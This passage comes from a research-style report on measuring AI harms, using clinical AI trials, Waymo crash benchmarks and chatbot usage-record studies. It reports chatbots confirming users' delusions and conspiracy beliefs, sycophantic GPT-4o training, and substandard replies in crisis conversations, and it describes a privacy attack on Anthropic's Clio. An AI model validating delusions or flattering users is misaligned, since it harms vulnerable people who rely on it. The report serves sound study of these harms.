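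Penda's staff reported two deaths during the rollout, one in each group. AI Consult had produced red warnings in both cases. The clinician in the comparison group could not see them because the tool ran there in shadow mode, which gives researchers a good comparison but can keep a potentially life-saving warning from a clinician. The clinician in the AI group may also have missed the warnings, because pop-ups were unreliable in the first weeks.

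*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial with patients' health as the main outcome. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which began at Penda four days after the rollout ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of family doctors judged each case without knowing the patient's group. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

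Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups had different shares of patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not establish that AI Consult made patients healthier or sicker.

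The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A fall to 1.5% would prevent about 2,000 failures a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, but a trial would need more than 30,000 patients to detect it reliably. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the rollout, which would make the groups more alike.

The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' written decisions. The odds that the panel found a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI (1.25 to 2.34). The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. Unlike in the rollout, clinicians in the trial had no extra incentive to use the tool, so its results reflect fairly ordinary conditions.

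### Driverless taxis

Waymo tests its driverless taxis on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. At first, a trained specialist sits behind the wheel and can take over. The company later removes the specialist and opens the service to passengers, usually on city streets before freeways.

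EVMagz reports that Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025. A year later, the total on Waymo's safety page was 271.3 million. The page compares the cars with human drivers on the number of crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault:

| Area | Driverless miles by June 2025 | Driverless miles by June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
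|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.4 million | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 29.9 million | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 16.5 million | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 3.2 million | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | Not listed | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 96 million | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

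Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

The count of Waymo's crashes is fairly reliable because the company doesn't choose which ones to disclose. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of automated vehicles to report every crash in which an airbag inflated or someone was allegedly injured. Waymo links each crash in its analysis to its federal report, so outsiders can check the count.

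### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where the taxis operate and official estimates of how far people drive there. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

The comparison with human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A fair comparison with a robotaxi uses the rate of one per 100 miles, because Waymo's mileage leaves out the miles driven by whoever collides with its cars.

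The researchers then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. They also allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. In simplified form, the benchmark is:

B = Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ ÷ mᵢ) ÷ 0.68

For each area i, cᵢ is the number of human-driven vehicles in injury crashes that police recorded, mᵢ is the number of miles people drove, and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

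The allowance for unreported crashes is the easiest part to question, because it is a national estimate and reporting varies by place. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and its cars also had 82% fewer of those.

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so its reported advantage in each city depends heavily on the benchmark. The reduction relative to that benchmark is largest in San Francisco, although Waymo's cars had a slightly higher crash rate there than in Phoenix.

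### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it suits a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its streets safer. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Waymo responds that nobody can calculate crash rates for sober drivers or taxi drivers in the same way, because no public data show how many miles they drive.

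Robotaxis and people may also drive in different conditions. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage estimates are annual averages, so the researchers cannot compare the two at the same hours. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar country road.

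The figures combine all versions of Waymo's software, so a good record from earlier versions could hide a fault in the latest. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that figure would probably be about the same if the cars prevented many serious injuries and had no effect on the much smaller number of deaths.

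A further objection is that Waymo carried out the analysis itself. However, it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has made a separate comparison. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than with human drivers. This measure includes crashes without injuries, so the 68% is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82%. In Austin, the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but they had driven few miles there by the end of 2024.

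Crash statistics also leave out problems that don't end in a collision. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck at railway crossings and stopped at intersections during a power cut. A car that blocks a road can delay an ambulance.

### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo's cars drove on California freeways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it later offered them in five areas. In May 2026, Waymo paused the rides because its cars had driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. In June, it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such cases.

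Waymo updated the software to better handle construction and emergency closures. By late July it was preparing to return to freeways around San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

The fault recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reported that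 Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix by late November.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its injury-crash rate even if that rate had included freeways. The cars could be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still endanger construction workers on a freeway.

Earlier testing may have missed the fault because a specialist behind the wheel would probably take over before the car reached the workers. Construction sites differ in cones, signs and lane layouts, so a fix that works at the known sites may fail at others.

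Because Waymo had introduced freeway driving as a separate step, California could withdraw permission for it and leave the city service running. Waymo put specialists back behind the wheel for freeway tests. Before the ban can be lifted, Waymo must show the department that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### Applying these methods to chatbots

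Penda and Waymo could each define an outcome before counting it, but a general chatbot has no obvious equivalent of an injury crash. Agweyu and colleagues write that even in primary care, it is still unclear which outcome best measures the value of a general-purpose tool. People use the same chatbot for help with recipes, homework and grief, so a developer would need several outcomes. For mental health, researchers could count psychiatric emergencies, which hospitals already record, but they would need users' permission to link hospital records to chatbot accounts.

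A rate also needs a denominator, such as miles driven or patients treated. Chatbot companies can count users, messages and hours exactly, while states only estimate how far people drive. The choice of denominator affects the result. If a new version keeps people talking for twice as long and the rate of harm per hour stays the same, the rate per user doubles. Outsiders can calculate either rate only if the company publishes the figures.

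Finding a comparison group is harder. Every group in an A/B test uses a chatbot, and people who never use chatbots differ from those who do. Using a chatbot could be compared with talking to a friend, a therapist or nobody. Penda's approach could work where an institution controls access to the chatbot. A group of universities that planned to give students a chatbot could choose at random which campuses got it first, then compare how many students at each needed counselling or hospital care.

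Chatbot harms are also harder to report. A robotaxi's sensors usually detect a collision, and Penda's staff can file a safety report when a patient is harmed, but a chatbot company may never learn that a user has stopped taking medication or gone to hospital. Even a strict duty to report known harms would miss many of these cases unless doctors, relatives and users could report them too.

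## What records of use reveal

A chatbot company seldom learns what happens to its users, but it stores their conversations with the chatbot. These records include people whom trials mostly miss, such as those who talk to a chatbot for hours or turn to it in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used such records to estimate how often signs of distress, dependence and delusion occur.

### From conversations to a published rate

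People cannot read all the records. OpenAI has a small team that reviews ChatGPT messages, but it faces more disturbing ones than it can handle, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. For large studies, companies therefore have language models do most of the reading, usually in six steps:

1. Analysts draw a sample of conversations, either at random or from a group such as heavy users.
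2. Software removes names and other personal details, or a model writes a summary that leaves them out.
3. A language model classifies each conversation using a written taxonomy, a list of categories with definitions and examples.
4. People label some conversations themselves, and the analysts compare these labels with the model's.
5. The analysts add up the labels and discard any group small enough to identify someone.
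6. The company publishes the rates, as a share of users, conversations or messages.

Anthropic built a system for this work, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and a description of what the user wanted. Another model converts that description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups with similar embeddings. Finally, a model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Analysts see the summaries but not the conversations.

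Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The models have instructions to omit private information, both when they describe a conversation and when they summarise a group of conversations. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another model then removes any summary that still contains private details. When Anthropic checked the results for 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final summaries.

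To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy in practice may be lower, because real conversations change topic more than artificial ones. Running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Analysts using Clio don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so they can discover uses that nobody planned. They can also spot patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

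### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI started from fixed questions instead. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt that asks a language model one question about a conversation, which it can answer yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of these gives a positive answer, the system asks related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Skipping these for conversations about, say, spreadsheets saves a great deal of computing.

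The classifiers ran automatically and kept only the labels, so nobody at OpenAI read the conversations in the main study. The researchers had checked each classifier on a small set of examples. They see the results as a description of broad patterns, not a precise account of individual conversations.

Published accounts of the study give different figures for its size. Phang and colleagues report over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million classifications, or about 12 per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which probably means the classifications. A separate preliminary analysis covered another 398,707 conversations.

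The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of them triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. But in the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would largely hide this group.

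The researchers also surveyed users through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though this was slightly more common among power users. The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations. This agreement suggests the classifiers detect something real, although people who answer a pop-up may differ from those who close it.

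Phang and colleagues then followed power users and fitted a straight line to each person's daily results. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a few people had more and more emotional conversations. The records could not show whether the chatbot or an event in those people's lives had caused the increase.

Records of use can mislead about causes, as a comparison of voice and text shows. In the preliminary analysis, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the MIT trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text chatbot's replies were more emotional. People who want to talk about their feelings may be more likely to choose voice.

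### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were among all ChatGPT users. The company's chief executive had recently put their number at 800 million a week, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so even very low rates correspond to many people:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
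|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added the three groups together to get nearly three million people, which is the maximum. OpenAI says the categories overlap, and if everyone in the smaller groups were also in one of the larger ones, the total could be as low as 1.2 million.

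The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count someone for the week. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, the first row would mean that people with signs of psychosis or mania each sent about four messages that showed those signs.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if different people did each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting how many of the people flagged in one week had been flagged before.

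### Classifier error at low prevalence

When a condition is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Two numbers describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, the classifier flags 630 of the 700 true cases. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. In total it flags 1,629 people, which is 0.163% of users and more than twice the true rate. Only 39% of the people it flags are true cases.

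In general, if p is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share of users that the classifier flags is:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The share of flagged users who are true cases, called the *precision*, is:

precision = Se × p ÷ q

Analysts who know the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for q to recover the true prevalence. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

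p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0007, or 0.07%.

The correction depends on an accurate figure for specificity. If the classifier still flagged 0.163% of users but its specificity were really 99.95%, the true prevalence would be 0.126%. With a specificity of 99.85%, it would be 0.014%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in specificity therefore changes the estimate ninefold. To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check the records of about 15,000 users who were not true cases.

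It takes less work to check the people the classifier has flagged. If clinicians read a random 1,000 flagged records and judged 39% to be true cases, the analysts could multiply q by that share and divide by the sensitivity:

p = q × precision ÷ Se = 0.163% × 0.39 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.07%

Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because it depends on cases that the classifier missed. In the example, the 998,371 unflagged users include 70 missed cases, or about one in 14,000. Reviewers could read thousands of unflagged users' records without finding one.

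False alarms also make changes look smaller. If the true prevalence doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the share of flagged users would rise by only 39%, from 0.163% to 0.226%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases. It says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. But it published the 0.07% figure without giving the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or saying whether it had corrected the figure. Depending on how OpenAI calculated it, the true rate could be well below 0.07% or above it. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

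### The claimed fall in bad replies

The 65–80% drop in substandard replies that OpenAI reported after its October 2025 update to GPT-5 refers to real use. The company also tested the new model in two other ways:

| Area | Fall in real use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall on hard conversations, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
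|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All the measures improved, so the new model probably did reply better. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the figures for real use are relative and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

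OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so the results may be flattering for the same reason as GPT-5's sycophancy scores. The clinicians were a more independent check, and they saw smaller improvements. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure how much the automated results exaggerate.

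When different clinicians judged whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each clinician rejected half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa, the measure of agreement used in the Nairobi study, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected only a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. These figures also cover only judgments of ChatGPT's replies. They don't show whether clinicians would agree about which users had signs of psychosis, and the 0.07% figure depends on that.

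Finally, the fall in real use comes from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. OpenAI had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The people using ChatGPT, and what they said to it, may have changed too. OpenAI could have isolated the new model's effect by giving it to a random half of users first.

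### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's rates describe the state users seem to be in. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a chatbot had made things worse. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, leaving out business customers.

The researchers studied *disempowerment*, which happens when someone comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The scale for beliefs runs from none to severe, and a conversation counts as severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.

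Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had been *actualised*, such as the user acting on a false belief. It then wrote descriptions of the behaviour, which the researchers grouped and summarised with Clio's methods.

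Claude posed a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Actual distortion appeared in 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, typically by sending a message that Claude had written for them. One summary describes users who told Claude "it wasn't me" after sending such messages to partners or relatives.

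In the worst conversations about beliefs, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or the police were watching them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Others believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude agreed. The false belief usually came from the user, who asked Claude to confirm it and then built on Claude's confirmation. Some people went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators, and most of them still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

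The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. Software development made up around 40% of all use, but less than 1% of those conversations had that potential. A company whose customers mostly write code would report a low overall rate even if its chatbot gave terrible advice about relationships.

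Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actualised harm as a probable lower bound, because many users who come to regret something never return to the conversation to say so. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. But false alarms would raise the figures. The narrow interval around 0.048% accounts only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes. In the validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but a moderate case that the model labelled severe would meet that standard. Since the classifier flagged only 0.048% of conversations, its false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than that, but even a rate of 0.02% would mean that about 300 of the 720 cases were not real. The researchers advise against treating the numbers as precise.

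Anthropic's 0.048% is a share of conversations and OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in a week, so the two can't be compared directly. If someone has ten conversations a week and each independently has a 0.048% chance of containing actualised distortion, their weekly risk is about 0.48%. If a few people account for most of the cases, the share of users affected is lower. The companies also measured different things, since a person can be psychotic without the chatbot having encouraged it, and can adopt a conspiracy theory without being psychotic.

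### Trends and user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among these, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months instead of appearing at once, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Personal topics also became more common, but the rate rose within those topics too. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users have reason to complain about bad code, so emotional conversations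 make up a larger share of those that are rated.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

OpenAI had used such ratings to train its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's training had a similar bias. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as replies picked without it, so the preference model neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

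### What the records leave out

None of these rates shows whether a chatbot caused the distress. Someone in early mania may sleep little, talk a lot and turn to ChatGPT at four in the morning because nobody else is awake. The records would look much the same if the late-night conversations had brought on the mania. Even when a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a delusion, it cannot show what the person would have believed without it. To find out, a company could run its classifiers on both groups in an A/B test.

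The records also stop when the user closes the chat. A person who writes about suicide and then stops replying may have called a friend, gone to hospital, switched to another chatbot or died. OpenAI counts a reply as good if it meets the company's standards, for example by directing the user to a crisis line, but it can't see whether the person called. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who regretted a message later asked for another script.

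It is also unclear whether the rates are high. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some will appear in any service with hundreds of millions of users, but this doesn't show that the rate among ChatGPT's users is normal. Comparing it with national health surveys is difficult because those usually cover the past year. Suppose 1% of adults have a certain kind of crisis each year and it lasts two weeks. On any given day, about 0.04% of adults would be in crisis (1% × 2 ÷ 52), and only some of them would mention it to a chatbot. ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population in age, country and income. Researchers would have to adjust for all of this before they could say whether 0.07% was more or less than expected.

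### Who chooses the categories and publishes the figures

Outsiders can't repeat these analyses because only the companies have the records. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, argues that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu, who quotes him, points out that OpenAI announced its 65–80% improvement in the subtitle of the post that gave its prevalence figures.

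The choice of categories also affects the results. OpenAI's 0.15% for suicide counts only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, and would have been higher if it had included people who hinted at suicidal thoughts. OpenAI classes an isolated delusion as less severe than psychosis or mania, so the 0.07% may leave out a user who is otherwise well but has become convinced that ChatGPT is conscious and in love with them. Each decision is defensible, but a company that makes all of them itself, after seeing the data, can end up with a flattering total without being dishonest.

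A company can also stop publishing these estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which appeared four months after the first estimates, described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new prevalence rates. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so if the earlier rate of 0.07% still applied, it would have meant about 630,000 people a week.

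OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives more data on ordinary use, drawn from a collection of aggregated statistics called Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) uses this data to report that practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. These figures show that OpenAI can track categories of conversation for years and publish the results, and it could do the same for signs of distress.

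Companies answer that conversations are private. Tamkin and colleagues also mention a commercial reason, that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. Privacy is a strong argument against releasing transcripts, but the companies themselves let people read some conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. OpenAI removes usernames and tries to remove other personal information, but it admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

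Research groups can open up their work without releasing any conversations by publishing their classifiers, as OpenAI has done for emotional use and Sharma and colleagues have done for their disempowerment ratings. Other companies could run the same prompts and produce comparable figures. Independent researchers can run the prompts only on conversations they can obtain, for example from users who agree to share them. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Researchers can use a sample like this one, chosen because something went wrong, to study how it went wrong, but not to estimate how often that happens.

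In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude's usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic published the resulting summaries and plans to admit more researchers. Testers it hired to attack the system's privacy protections could not identify any users.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, are less confident about those protections. In tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations, their attack recovered a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. They argue that Anthropic's audit did not consider that one of the outside researchers, or someone they know, could be the attacker, and that wider access makes such an attack more likely. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access.

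This objection applies mainly to written summaries, which can include details about one person. A weekly percentage reveals far less. Companies can also protect counts with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Tamkin and colleagues write that this is difficult with Clio's text, but it works well for large numbers. Adding or subtracting a few dozen people would not visibly change a count of 560,000.

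Privacy is harder to protect when outsiders want to check a published rate. An auditor would need to read perhaps 1,000 of the flagged conversations to estimate how many were false alarms, and these are among the most private conversations a company holds. OpenAI or Anthropic could ask the users for permission, but people may be unable to give it during a psychotic episode, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. The alternative is to let a few auditors with a duty of confidentiality read the conversations on the company's own computers, as some of its contractors already do.

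## Surveys, public posts and case reports

Outsiders can't see the conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic analyse, but they can question users, read public posts, and study cases that reach a clinic or a court. These sources can also cover what happens away from the chat, such as lost friendships or hospital stays.

### Surveys at one moment

In early 2026, the polling firm Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal subjects with a chatbot, according to The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. About half (51%) found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends and 37% for psychologists.

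Surveys disagree about whether people who use AI companions are worse off. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* summarises a large survey of Japanese adults that linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that how much they used companions did not directly predict loneliness.

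Survey findings also depend on the questions used. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but the groups differed little in loneliness. Asking only about feeling cared for would have made AI companions look far more helpful.

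### Surveys repeated over a year

Researchers can get some evidence about what came first by questioning the same people again. In its simplest form, the analysis uses two equations:

L₂ = aL₁ + bU₁ + e

U₂ = cU₁ + dL₁ + f

L is loneliness, U is chatbot use, the subscripts mark the first and second surveys, and e and f are the variation the equations don't explain. Because the first equation includes L₁, b measures the difference in later loneliness between people who were equally lonely at the start but used chatbots to different degrees. A positive b suggests that use makes people lonelier, and a positive d suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots, though both can be true.

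Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, examined whether using chatbots for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts using them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart, and 979 people completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26–30% of participants reported using chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

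People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

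In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that feelings of isolation change easily, while a sense of social connection is closer to a stable self-image. The isolation result could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The French trial of personal conversations with AI makes the isolation result more believable, because people randomly assigned to those conversations also became lonelier.

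Repeated surveys cannot rule out that a change in someone's life affected both their use of AI and their loneliness. The MIT trial's comparison of heavy and light users had the same problem. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves, new relationships and new children, but these questions may miss a gradual decline in a marriage or in someone's health.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people in the United States who were already regular users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. About 12 months later, they reached 439 of them (37%) again, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots.

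The researchers measured how much users relied on chatbots for company, how much they confided in them, and the intensity of their use. Intensity combined daily time with questions such as whether participants would be sorry to lose the chatbots. Six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support gave a well-being score. Their main model for intensity was:

W₂ = rW₁ + bX₂ + cX₁ + controls

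W is well-being, X is intensity of use, and the controls include age, gender and relationship status. With all scores in standard deviations, r was 0.75, b was −0.08 (95% interval −0.14 to −0.01) and c was −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06). Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, with a coefficient of 0.42 from X₁ to X₂. Multiplying this by b gives about −0.03, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the part of the link between early use and later well-being that is explained by continued use. They found similarly small figures for confiding in chatbots and for one of their two measures of companionship.

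The weak point is b, because X₂ and W₂ come from the same survey. If someone's well-being fell during the year and they then turned to chatbots, b would be negative even though the chatbots had not caused the fall. Adding c to the −0.03 gives about −0.06, which is roughly the link between early use and later well-being if one ignores later use. This link is very small, though the use clearly came before the well-being it is compared with.

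Zhang and colleagues also propose that chatbots replace human company. In the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time spent with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers did not ask about in-person time in the first survey, so they cannot show that it fell. People with little company may have used chatbots more.

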